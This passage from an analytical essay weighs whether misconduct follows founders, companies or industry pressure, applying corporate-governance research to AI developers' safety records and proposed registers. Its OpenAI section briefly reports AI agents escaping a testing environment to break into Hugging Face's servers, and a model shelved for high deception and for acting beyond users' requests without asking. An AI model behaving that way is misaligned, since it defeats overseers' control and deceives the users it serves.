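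Comparing the same company under its founder and under a successor is better than comparing different companies, but the founder nearly always comes first, so the successor also takes over an older company. The company's age seems to matter. Abebe and Acharya (2022), in *Founder CEOs and corporate environmental violations*, found that founder-led companies in the S&P 1500 had fewer environmental violations than others between 2009 and 2018, but that the relationship reversed as companies aged. If so, a founder does not have one fixed effect for the model to estimate, because the same person's influence may go from good to bad as the company ages.

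Researchers can also compare how employees behave before, during and after their time at the founder's company. If engineers break more rules there than they did before or do afterwards, something about working there is probably responsible. But they all worked under the founder while they were there, so this comparison can separate the company's influence from the employees' own, but not from the founder's.

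Incentives sometimes change while the founder stays. *Earnings management around founder CEO reappointments and successions in family firms* examined listed family companies whose chief executive was up for reappointment or about to hand over. Companies that reappointed their founder had inflated earnings beforehand, but other family companies had not. A lasting trait cannot by itself explain that timing, though it may explain why founders responded to an upcoming reappointment and other family chief executives did not.

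### Better accounts but more investigations

Bai and colleagues used freedom-of-information requests to obtain records of closed investigations by the SEC's enforcement division, which conducts them in secret. Their sample covers 2,882 companies from 1997 to 2016.

| Outcome in a given year | All companies | Difference under a founder |
|---|---|---|
| SEC investigation | 4.4% | 0.8 points higher |
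| SEC letter questioning the annual report | 27% | 2 points higher |
| Shareholder lawsuit | 13% | 11 points lower |
| Correction that reduced past earnings | 9% | No clear difference |
| SEC accounting enforcement action | 1.4% | No clear difference |

The extra 0.8 percentage points make an investigation 18 percent more likely than at the average company. The gap is small in absolute terms, about 5 investigations per 100 company-years under founders and 4 under other chief executives, and an investigation does not establish wrongdoing.

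The published accounts of founder-led companies gave little reason for suspicion. Their discretionary accruals, a possible sign of manipulated earnings, were about 5 percent smaller than average. The estimated reduction in their risk of shareholder lawsuits seems implausibly large, since it equals most of the average company's risk, and it is statistically significant only at the weak 10 percent level.

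A company's founder status rarely changes, so researchers who study founders cannot simply compare each company with itself over time. Bai and colleagues therefore looked separately at founders who left because of death or illness, and found that the chance of an investigation fell by about 15 percentage points over the following years.

That is almost twenty times the gap to be explained. Before the departures, the SEC's investigation rate for these companies was 11 or 12 points higher than for other founder-led companies, so much of the fall may be a return to normal. Investigators may also lose interest in a company once the person they were watching has gone.

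Another of their tests relied on whether the chief executive had founded an earlier company, and assumed that this would not in itself attract investigators. But people who have founded several companies are often well known, and the researchers' own results suggest that fame attracts investigations.

### Whether founders behave better, hide more or attract attention

Extra scrutiny is the best-supported explanation for the investigations. The gap between founders and other chief executives was wider when the chief executive took a larger share of the top five executives' pay, which the researchers treat as a sign of power. It was also wider for chief executives who kept stock options they could have cashed in, a sign of overconfidence, and for those whose names drew more Google searches. The SEC relies partly on tips, and a famous founder probably attracts more of them.

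If the SEC is quicker to suspect founder-led companies, a smaller share of their investigations should end in charges. That would be true if these companies receive more investigations but no more enforcement actions. The evidence for this is weak, however, because the study could easily have missed an increase in enforcement actions. They are so rare that an 18 percent increase would raise the enforcement rate by only a quarter of a percentage point.

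Founders may also behave better, at least in their financial reporting. They have more to lose than a hired manager if the company is disgraced. Zhong, Ren and Ren (2022) argue in *Founder CEOs, personal incentives, and corporate social irresponsibility* that founders identify with their companies and so avoid conduct that could damage them. *Entrepreneurs and Corporate Social Irresponsibility* (2024) argues instead that founders can identify with a company so closely that they protect it at other people's expense, and finds support for this in more than 4,000 company-years of data.

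UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Every founder needs a second-in-command. Here's why* describes research on 504 public companies and 217 startup founders. The founder-led public companies had higher rates of fraud, corruption and toxic culture, though the risks were lower when the founder had a strong deputy who was not a founder. Some of the difference may come from better detection, since well-known founders attract attention.

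Both arguments about attachment could be right in different circumstances. A founder whose company is doing well has a strong reason to avoid a scandal, while one whose company is about to fail may see breaking a rule as the only way to save it. Misconduct meant to save the company is for the company's benefit, like the Volkswagen fraud. Data on large public companies are poorly suited to finding it, because they leave out founders whose companies failed early.

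The possibility that founders hide more is the hardest to test, because successful concealment leaves no record. University of St.Gallen's *A fish rots from the head down* (2026) describes a study of fifteen years at Theranos, the blood-testing startup whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, went to prison for defrauding investors. The researchers used court testimony, internal emails and private messages to follow how employees reacted to the fraud. They found that founders can control both what employees know and how they interpret it, for example by presenting a questionable practice as necessary for the mission. Employees alternated between excusing and condemning what they saw, and often reported it only after a long period of doubt.

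Theranos is a single case that became famous because its fraud was exposed, so it cannot show how often founders hide misconduct. It does show that a company with few layers of management and a committed staff can still be secretive. Large public companies have auditors, who make false accounts harder to hide. Outsiders usually have much less access to an AI developer's safety tests than auditors have to a company's accounts, so a clean safety record is weaker evidence of good conduct than clean accounts are.

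### When the board cannot dismiss the chief executive

*Accounting Irregularities and Executive Turnover in Founder-Managed Firms* (Leone and Liu, 2010) covers 96 newly public companies that disclosed accounting irregularities. Among chief executives who were founders, 29 percent lost their jobs, compared with 49 percent of the others.

Finance chiefs were more likely to leave when the chief executive was a founder. The magazine CFO reports that where a founder kept the top job, about 60 percent of finance chiefs left, twice the rate under non-founder chief executives who stayed. Leone also told the magazine that more than 80 percent of all finance chiefs under founders lost their jobs, but by the other figures the total would be only 72 percent even if every finance chief left whenever the founder did. All of these percentages are rough because they come from 96 companies split between two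 groups.

Leone and Liu suspect that boards sometimes blame the finance chief to protect a founder they value more. Finance chiefs fired by founder-led companies were less likely than other fired finance chiefs to face SEC enforcement and more likely to find another job. Founder-led companies also fired their finance chiefs more often, which would be surprising if the lower rate of enforcement only reflected milder irregularities.

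In 2006, Bradley Harris, the finance chief of GMH Community Trust, wrote to the board about pressure from his boss to adopt aggressive accounting. The audit committee found no wrongdoing, but the company decided on the same day to correct its earnings and fire Harris. If boards use finance chiefs as scapegoats, anyone who judges executives by their dismissals will sometimes blame a finance chief for a founder's misconduct.

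Even if a board has a legitimate reason to keep a founder, such as knowledge of the company that nobody else has, the founder has less to fear from being caught. Founders also seem to be protected when results are poor. Kowalewski, Majda-Kariozen and Socha, in *Founder Involvement in CEO Turnover*, examined 484 changes of chief executive between 2000 and 2015 and found that boards were less likely to fire a poorly performing founder than a poorly performing outsider. Boards were also less likely to dismiss the chief executive when a founder was a board member, so the protection can extend to a successor.

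Voting control further strengthens the founder's position. Shareholders normally elect the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, but some companies give founders shares with extra votes. If a company has 100 shares and the founder's 10 carry ten votes each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes and can replace any director who proposes a dismissal. Bai and colleagues note that in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg used such shares to block a proposal from several institutional investors to separate the posts of chief executive and chair at Facebook. Investors can still force out a founder who has extra votes, as they did with Travis Kalanick at Uber.

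Some evidence suggests that these checks reduce misconduct. Eugster, Kowalewski and Spiewanowski (2022), in *Internal Governance Mechanisms and Corporate Misconduct*, studied 2,844 American companies outside finance, whether or not a founder ran them. Violations were more common where the chief executive also chaired the board and less common where the company had large outside shareholders, who lose much of their influence when a founder controls the votes. But violations were also more common on boards with more independent directors. This does not prove that such directors do harm, since companies in trouble may appoint them in response, but it is a reason to doubt that adding them will make up for a founder's control.

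A strong deputy sees more of the company's daily work than a board does, as UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School points out. But the deputy's independence is limited if the founder can fire anyone who objects.

Founders' control of their companies also keeps them in place after a scandal. Outsiders therefore can't see whether the wrongdoing continues under a new leader or follows the founder to a new employer, which would help them classify the company.

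## What the record of AI developers shows

Founders run all five AI developers in the table below, so none of them shows how a leading developer behaves under a hired chief executive. Their records are also short, because the main safety commitments date only from 2023. The few case histories available support industry pressure as an explanation somewhat better than bad apples or bad barrels. But the developers differ too much for competition to explain everything.

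| Developer (December 2026) | Chief executive | Founder? | Who can remove him |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Yes | The board, whose directors a nonprofit foundation appoints |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Yes | The board, most of whose directors an independent trust elects |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | Yes | Nobody without his consent |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Yes | In practice, nobody without his consent |
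| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Yes | Alphabet, Google's parent company |

Musk is the hardest to remove. SpaceX absorbed xAI in 2026, and *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reports that he has since renamed the AI business twice. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before first selling shares to the public, its Class B shares carry ten votes each and the right to elect most of the directors. Only a vote of those shares can remove Musk, according to Fortune (2026), and he controls them. Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) puts his share of all votes at more than 82 percent.

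Zuckerberg also controls most of the votes at his company. Hassabis has less control over DeepMind, because he and his co-founders sold it to Google in 2014.

### Anthropic's safety framework under the same founders

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and all seven founders still shared control of it in October 2026. By then they had weakened their best-known safety commitment, which makes Anthropic the clearest case of leaders who stayed while their circumstances changed.

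The commitment was the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a set of if-then promises. If a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and release. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the policy was the first framework of its kind and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

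Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start, and the company later widened it. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version dates from October 2024, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It required only that a competitor be about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the promise.

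| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If Anthropic cannot keep risks acceptable | Pause development and release | No promise to pause |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required |
| Protecting future models from theft by hostile states | Required | Recommended for the whole industry |
| If competitors do less | Start with strong safeguards, and perhaps lower them | Start with weaker safeguards, and raise them if competitors do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
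| Public report on overall risk | No regular report | Every three to six months |

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, so the results were weak evidence for persuading other companies or governments to act. Governments had acted slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. Some safeguards planned for later models looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organization RAND, for example, considers its highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

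Industry pressure can explain why the same seven people made a promise in 2023 and withdrew it in 2026, but a lasting trait cannot by itself. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. But a company that weakens a promise has an interest in blaming its competitors, just as the Volkswagen defendants had an interest in blaming their superiors.

The founders may also have learned from experience. In 2023 nobody had much practice at testing models for dangerous abilities, and a company that finds that its tests are ambiguous has a reason to rewrite a policy that depends on them, even if it has no competitors.

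A less flattering possibility is that the founders would never have paused. Williams and Freund thought a pause unlikely even before the policy changed. If they are right, the founders' likely conduct hardly changed in 2026, and the new policy only described it more accurately. Leaders who habitually promise more than they will do could take that habit to another company, so the case against the bad-apple explanation is weaker than it first appears.

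The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund think that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it and then using the exception. But they add that many people had taken the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments.

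The change does not clearly count as misconduct. The policy was voluntary, and Anthropic announced the revision before its models reached the levels whose requirements it had dropped. It also kept the safeguards already in force. But it is hard to hold a company to a promise it can rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0, so anyone outside the company who checks its conduct must first work out which version applied at the time.

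### Anthropic's stock market listing as a test

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. The founders stayed in charge, but their wealth now has a daily market price and they answer to public investors, who may care more about growth. If the company's conduct on safety changes after the listing, the founders' characters are unlikely to be the whole reason.

Anthropic designed its structure to limit that pressure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's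 dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of shares, only one of them for sale.

These arrangements do more to protect the founders from investors than to protect the public from the founders. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company for as long as they stay, that they and the employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust would take over only once enough founders had left. If this is right, the listing leaves the same people in control, which is useful for the test, though not reassuring.

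Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion. But it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, and it needs rapid growth to pay for that.

Under the new policy, outsiders can check whether Anthropic issues its risk reports every three to six months, meets its published safety goals, and keeps its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI offers a rough comparison because it has not listed. *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman called it an "ill-advised moment" to list, given concerns about AI safety. If Anthropic weakens its safeguards after listing and OpenAI doesn't, the listing becomes a plausible cause.

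The comparison will still be crude, because Anthropic's founders chose when to list and the two companies differ in many other ways. A few weeks of trading is also far too short a period to judge by, since Boeing's panel failure came four years after the company changed chief executives.

### OpenAI after Altman's removal and return

OpenAI briefly looked as if it would offer the opposite comparison, the same company without its founder. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days he had his job back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

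Altman's removal lasted only five days, which is too short to show how OpenAI would behave under someone else. On paper, he was among the easiest of the five chief executives to remove, but his return shows that a board's legal power to dismiss a founder may have little effect when the staff and investors support him.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is the fullest reply to the old board's accusation, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning because OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024.

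Another accusation came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. According to Dupré, Murati said under oath that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe this was true. Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that Altman and OpenAI won. But the suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle whose account of the conversation is right. Murati also now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab.

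Many of OpenAI's safety staff have left since 2023. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led its research on controlling future AI systems, left in the same week. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had more to do and promised to do it. Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. Two people who were similarly placed to judge the company therefore gave very different accounts of it when they left.

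In October 2026 OpenAI fired three other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni said he believed the company had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies.

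Korbak's account concerned an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate.

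If OpenAI's account is right, the company was enforcing its rules, and the firings are weak evidence about safety. If the researchers are right, disputes of this kind have continued even though different people are now raising the concerns. A few difficult employees would then be an unlikely cause of the trouble in 2024, which would favor the bad-barrel explanation. But Altman was in charge throughout, so his own conduct would explain the disputes just as well.

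Even if OpenAI's leaders are not unethical, selection could also play a part, as it did in the experiments by Cialdini and colleagues. Employees who worry most about safety have the strongest reason to leave any developer that seems to neglect it, so those who stay might accept more risk.

The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals had made others less willing to disagree openly about safety. If so, the company's public record could improve simply because fewer people complain.

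OpenAI's overseers have gained some formal powers. Not For Private Gain, a group that had criticized the company's plans to restructure, reports that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can halt a model's release and that only it can appoint the operating company's directors. The foundation has also added Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has evaluated AI systems for the US government, to its board and its safety committee. Better controls are a change in the barrel, so if OpenAI's conduct improves while Altman remains, they may be part of the reason.

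### What leaders took to other companies

Musk has run car, rocket, social media and AI companies, each with its own regulators. His record across companies is therefore the best documented of any AI developer's leader, and regulators have accused several of his companies of breaking rules.

In September 2018 the SEC accused Musk of misleading investors by tweeting that he had secured funding to take the carmaker Tesla private. He and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle, without admitting or denying the accusation, and he stepped down as chairman for three years. In 2023 a jury found that he was not liable to investors who had sued over the same tweets.

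Two later cases were about safety. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the federal road-safety regulator concluded that the cars' Autopilot system might do too little to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla did not accept the analysis but agreed to the recall. In September 2024 the FAA proposed fining SpaceX about $633,000, alleging that the company had not followed the terms of its licences in two launches in 2023. SpaceX rejected the allegations.

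Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 is more informative than any of these, because he did not build the company. He renamed it X and later merged it into xAI. Before the purchase, in May 2022, Twitter had agreed to pay $150 million to settle accusations that it had used phone numbers collected for security purposes to target advertising. But its previous management had checked the identity of well-known users before giving them a blue tick, and Musk began selling the tick to anyone. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it found that the new system deceived users. Musk publicly rejected the decision.

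The change to the blue tick reversed Twitter's old practice, so it is hard to attribute to the company's old culture. This supports the view that wrongdoing follows people. But Musk's arrival was not the only change, since most of the staff left after the purchase and the company took on heavy debt. The change to the tick was also a public business decision that a regulator later found unlawful, which is different from secretly rigging a test.

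The accusations against Musk's companies in several industries fit the bad-apple explanation, but it is unclear how many similar companies would face under other leaders. Carmakers and rocket companies deal with safety regulators constantly, so Tesla should be compared with other carmakers and SpaceX with other launch companies. Musk's fame may also attract accusations, as Bai and colleagues suspected it does for founders in general. Even a perfect comparison would not show how Musk would behave under a board that could dismiss him.

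Elon Musk's record at other AI developers adds little. He left OpenAI in February 2018, a year before it created a for-profit subsidiary, and founded xAI in 2023 (Legum 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). When he left OpenAI, it had made few of the safety commitments that matter now.

Before running OpenAI, Altman was president of Y Combinator, which invests in startups, from 2014 to 2019. But Y Combinator held only small stakes in those companies and, as he told Fortune, could not order them to do anything, so his time there is weak evidence of how he would treat a safety promise.

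The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic offer a better comparison, since both companies develop the same kind of product. If concern for safety follows people, Anthropic should have behaved differently from OpenAI. It did at first, publishing its safety framework in September 2023, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months.

That is some evidence that the founders brought a different approach with them. But the quick imitation soon made the companies more alike, and by 2026 Anthropic had dropped the strongest part of its framework. The founders' approach seems to have affected what the company did first more than what it could sustain alone. The founders also designed the company's legal structure, so the effect of the people is again hard to separate from the effect of the company.

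Other former OpenAI leaders have started companies more recently. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Murati's Thinking Machines Lab followed in 2025. Both companies are still too young to have much of a record, but if they eventually publish safety commitments, researchers will be able to compare three groups who left the same employer.

### The same lapses under different leaders

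In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, all five developers signed voluntary commitments on AI safety. They agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to be open about how they applied them. Within about a year, three of them had released important models without the usual safety report or had published the report late. These reports, called system cards or model cards, describe how a company tested a model and what it found.

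| Developer | What happened in 2025 | The company's side |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, about three weeks before its safety report | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI | Released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report | The model was not among its most advanced |
| xAI | Missed its own May deadline for a final safety framework, and released Grok 4 in July without a safety report | An adviser said it had tested for dangerous abilities; it published both documents in August |

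The three companies have different founders, legal structures and sources of money. As with the seven makers of diesel engines, a shared cause is more likely than three separate ones, and the obvious candidate is the race to release models before competitors do. That race could also explain late reports, because they take time to write and no customer is waiting for them.

The companies also wrote similar exceptions into their promises. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its exception, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would publicly announce the adjustment. Because the clause depends on what competitors do, it is fairly direct evidence that OpenAI was thinking about them when it wrote the clause.

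Imitation could produce the same pattern. Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so if it adds an exception, others may copy the wording without facing the same pressure. Williams and Freund worry that some will use the 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding new reports or safety goals. The remedy depends on the cause. If developers mostly copy one another, one respected company that keeps a strict promise could improve the others, but if they are mainly responding to strong competition, that company would fall behind.

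Differences between AI developers count against a purely industry-wide explanation. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies on safety. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. The grades depend on the panel's judgment and on what each company chose to publish, so a careful but secretive developer would do badly. But these five companies compete for much the same customers and engineers, and competition alone should not make one far more open than another.

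The two developers with the lowest grades are also the two whose founders nobody can remove. That fits the idea that a founder with secure control has less to fear from outside criticism, but with only five companies, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. The companies also differ in other ways. Meta, for example, had long released many of its models for anyone to download, which raises different safety questions than keeping models on a company's own servers.

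Developers sometimes resist the pressure to release. On 28 September 2026, eleven days before it announced the three dismissals, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it did so because the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

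Shelving a finished model costs money and gives competitors time, so it is better evidence of a company's priorities than any promise. It is hard to reconcile with the view that competition always overrides safety, or that OpenAI's leaders or culture always put the product first. It doesn't show that the company would also shelve a model that was dangerous but pleasant to use. Customers dislike an assistant that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so safety and commercial interest both largely favored shelving this one. The break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier had also made another such failure more damaging.

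Altman told Fortune in September that, if slowing down became necessary, he would be willing to tell investors that OpenAI had to act "extremely against your financial interest". Nothing has yet tested that statement. In the same interview he predicted that the leading developers would agree on some joint approach to safety risks. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as a sign that the company will slow down only together with the rest of the industry. If the two companies reach such an agreement and then strengthen their commitments under the same founders, that would suggest industry pressure was the main reason those commitments had weakened.

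## Whether to keep records on people or on companies

All five leading AI developers still have a founder in charge, so nobody has seen how much a developer's conduct on safety changes when its chief executive leaves for good. Regulators, investors and customers must still decide whether to record a broken promise under the company's name, the leader's or both. The choice makes little difference while the leader stays, but once the leader leaves, anyone who has kept only one record will tend to make poor forecasts.

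### A forecast for the leader and one for the company

Suppose a company breaks d more promises per 100 than the average company does. Part of that excess comes from its leader and the rest from the company. If the two parts are unrelated and the record contains no luck or measurement error, then

expected personal part = d × V(person) ÷ (V(person) + V(company)).

V(person) is the variance of the leaders' contributions, and V(company) is that of the companies' contributions. The fraction they form is the person share. If leaders differ a great deal and companies hardly at all, a very bad record probably comes from an unusual leader. (The formula is exact if both contributions follow a bell curve, and otherwise gives the best straight-line forecast.)

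To use invented rates, if the average company breaks 10 promises in 100 and company A breaks 30, d is 20. The person share was about 0.65 in Assadi's all-brokers sample and about 0.13 in Li and colleagues' data on company culture. With a share of 0.65, A's leader accounts for 13 of the 20 extra broken promises and the company for 7.

| Person share | Expected lapses at an otherwise average company that hires A's leader | Expected lapses at A under an average successor |
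|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 23 | 17 |
| 0.13 | 12.6 | 27.4 |

An investor who ignores A's record once the leader leaves will expect 10 lapses, which is 7 too few in the first case and 17.4 too few in the second. An investor who ignores the leader's past when judging the next company will also expect 10, which is 13 too few in the first case and 2.6 too few in the second. The leader's record is more useful in the first case and the company's in the second, but it isn't safe to ignore either record in either case.

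The forecasts are averages over many such cases. If companies' rates typically differ from the average by 10 lapses, a forecast based on the higher share will typically be about 5 too high or too low.

### Why neither share fits AI developers

Brokers mostly cheat alone and for their own gain, whereas a developer that skips a safety test needs many people to go along with it. Removing the part of Assadi's figures that chance alone would produce also brings the share closer to 0.5 and changes both forecasts in the table to 20.

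The lower share comes from what executives say to analysts, which may have little to do with whether they keep promises. It would also rise from 0.13 to 0.81 if researchers attributed to chief executives all the variation that could come from either them or their companies.

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the group it came from. If five developers had identical pay schemes and controls but very different leaders, the person share would be close to 1, even though changing the pay scheme might greatly change conduct at all five. Nobody can estimate the share for AI developers until some of them change leaders.

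The formula also assumes that leaders and companies are unrelated, which is doubtful because boards choose leaders who suit them. If A's board likes executives who cut corners, the successor will be more likely than average to do so, and A will improve less than the table suggests.

Luck affects developers' records more than company A's, because no developer has made 100 comparable promises. Suppose an average developer makes 10 promises and has a 10 percent chance of breaking each. It has a 7 percent chance of breaking three or more, and among five such developers there is about a 30 percent chance that at least one will. That developer's lapse rate would be at least as high as company A's, even though it was no more likely to break a promise than the other four.

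The calculation does not capture pressure on the whole industry. If competition pushed every developer to 30 lapses in 100, each would match the average and d would be zero. A record-keeper who only compared developers with one another would miss the problem, so the record also has to track the industry's overall lapse rate over time.

### A register that covers both

Under FINRA's disclosure rule, BrokerCheck, the public database behind the research on brokers, already covers both brokerage firms and the people who work for them or used to. A broker's report stays public for ten years after he leaves the industry. After that, FINRA shows only more serious matters, such as criminal convictions, regulators' penalties and arbitration cases won by customers. According to FINRA's *BrokerCheck FAQ*, former brokers stay visible because they may seek other positions of trust with investors.

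Some entries connect people with firms. A firm's report shows whether it is subject to the Taping Rule, which requires a firm to record its brokers' calls with customers if too many of those brokers came from firms that regulators had disciplined. Under the rule, a large group of brokers from disciplined firms is a risk in itself, so regulators don't have to assume that any particular broker is dishonest. This makes sense whether the disciplined firms hired dishonest people or taught their brokers bad habits.

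A firm's report also lists its earlier names and predecessors, so the firm cannot hide its record by renaming itself. A register of AI developers would need to list these too, because Elon Musk has already renamed his AI business twice.

BrokerCheck has weaker safeguards for accuracy. It can show a customer's complaint that is more than two years old even if nobody settled it or ruled on it. Brokers can add a comment, and they can dispute a factual error if they supply documents, but they cannot appeal FINRA's decision. FINRA usually defers to whoever reported the information, which may be the broker's former employer, and leaves the entry unchanged if that employer no longer exists.

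### Approval before the job starts

British regulators try to catch unsuitable people before they take a job. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank or investment firm needs a regulator's approval to appoint someone to a senior role. For many less senior jobs, the firm itself must certify that the person is fit to do the work. The Financial Conduct Authority says the regime is meant to hold senior managers accountable and maintain standards of behavior throughout the industry.

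A person's record also follows them from one employer to the next. Under the rules in the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), a former employer must supply a reference on a standard form within four weeks of a request. The reference goes to the new employer, not the public. A mistake in it therefore does less damage than one on BrokerCheck, but customers cannot use the reference.

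Hill and Shapira (2026) explain in *Accountability for Flawed Corporate Culture* that the regime also sets out in advance what each senior manager is responsible for, including the firm's culture. An AI developer could similarly name the executive who decides whether a model has passed its safety tests. If the company later skipped a test, outsiders would know who had the authority to prevent that, and it would be harder to blame a junior engineer.

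Approval could also limit founders whom no board can dismiss. A regulator that could refuse or withdraw approval would have a power over Musk or Mark Zuckerberg that their own shareholders lack. That power is a good reason for caution, because a government could use it to remove an executive for political reasons.

British regulators now plan to scale the regime back. In October 2026 they proposed ending certification for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), and the FCA estimated that the proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) announced that significantly fewer roles would need enhanced checks. For some roles, firms would only have to notify the FCA of an appointment. Lawyers quoted in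 Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that this could let the wrong people in.

Cost is a weaker objection to a register for AI, which could start with a few dozen executives. But British regulators can compare an applicant with thousands of people in similar jobs, while nobody has comparable experience judging who is fit to run an AI developer.

### How prosecutors weigh a company's past

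American prosecutors keep a record on the company but give it more weight if the same people are still there. Under the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, they give the most weight to recent criminal cases in the United States and to past misconduct that involved the same staff or happened under the same management. Criminal cases more than ten years old usually count for less, as do civil and regulatory cases more than five years old.

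Prosecutors also ask whether the old and new offences had the same root cause. In a heavily regulated industry, they compare the company's record with those of similar companies, which partly accounts for industry pressure. They give little weight to misconduct at an acquired business before the purchase if the buyer has corrected the causes and brought the business under a sound compliance program.

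This roughly matches the arithmetic, which implies that A's record should count for less after its leader leaves but should still count. The danger is that a company can make its record count for less by dismissing someone. Prosecutors give credit for replacing the managers responsible, and a board that wants the credit may dismiss a manager it can easily spare, whether or not that manager was responsible.

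Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that, under a newer policy, a criminal case from the past five years now counts against a company that seeks leniency, and so does an older one if the misconduct was similar. Counting older, similar cases fits the bad-barrel explanation. When a company commits similar offences fifteen years apart, different executives will often have been in charge, so something in the company is a plausible common cause.

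The Department of Justice expects the same policy to help it find and charge the people responsible quickly. The department says it will decline to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates and puts things right, unless there are certain aggravating circumstances. A record of AI developers should also give credit for self-reporting. Otherwise the most open developer will have the longest list of lapses, and the others will learn not to report theirs.

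### Who answers for a company's culture

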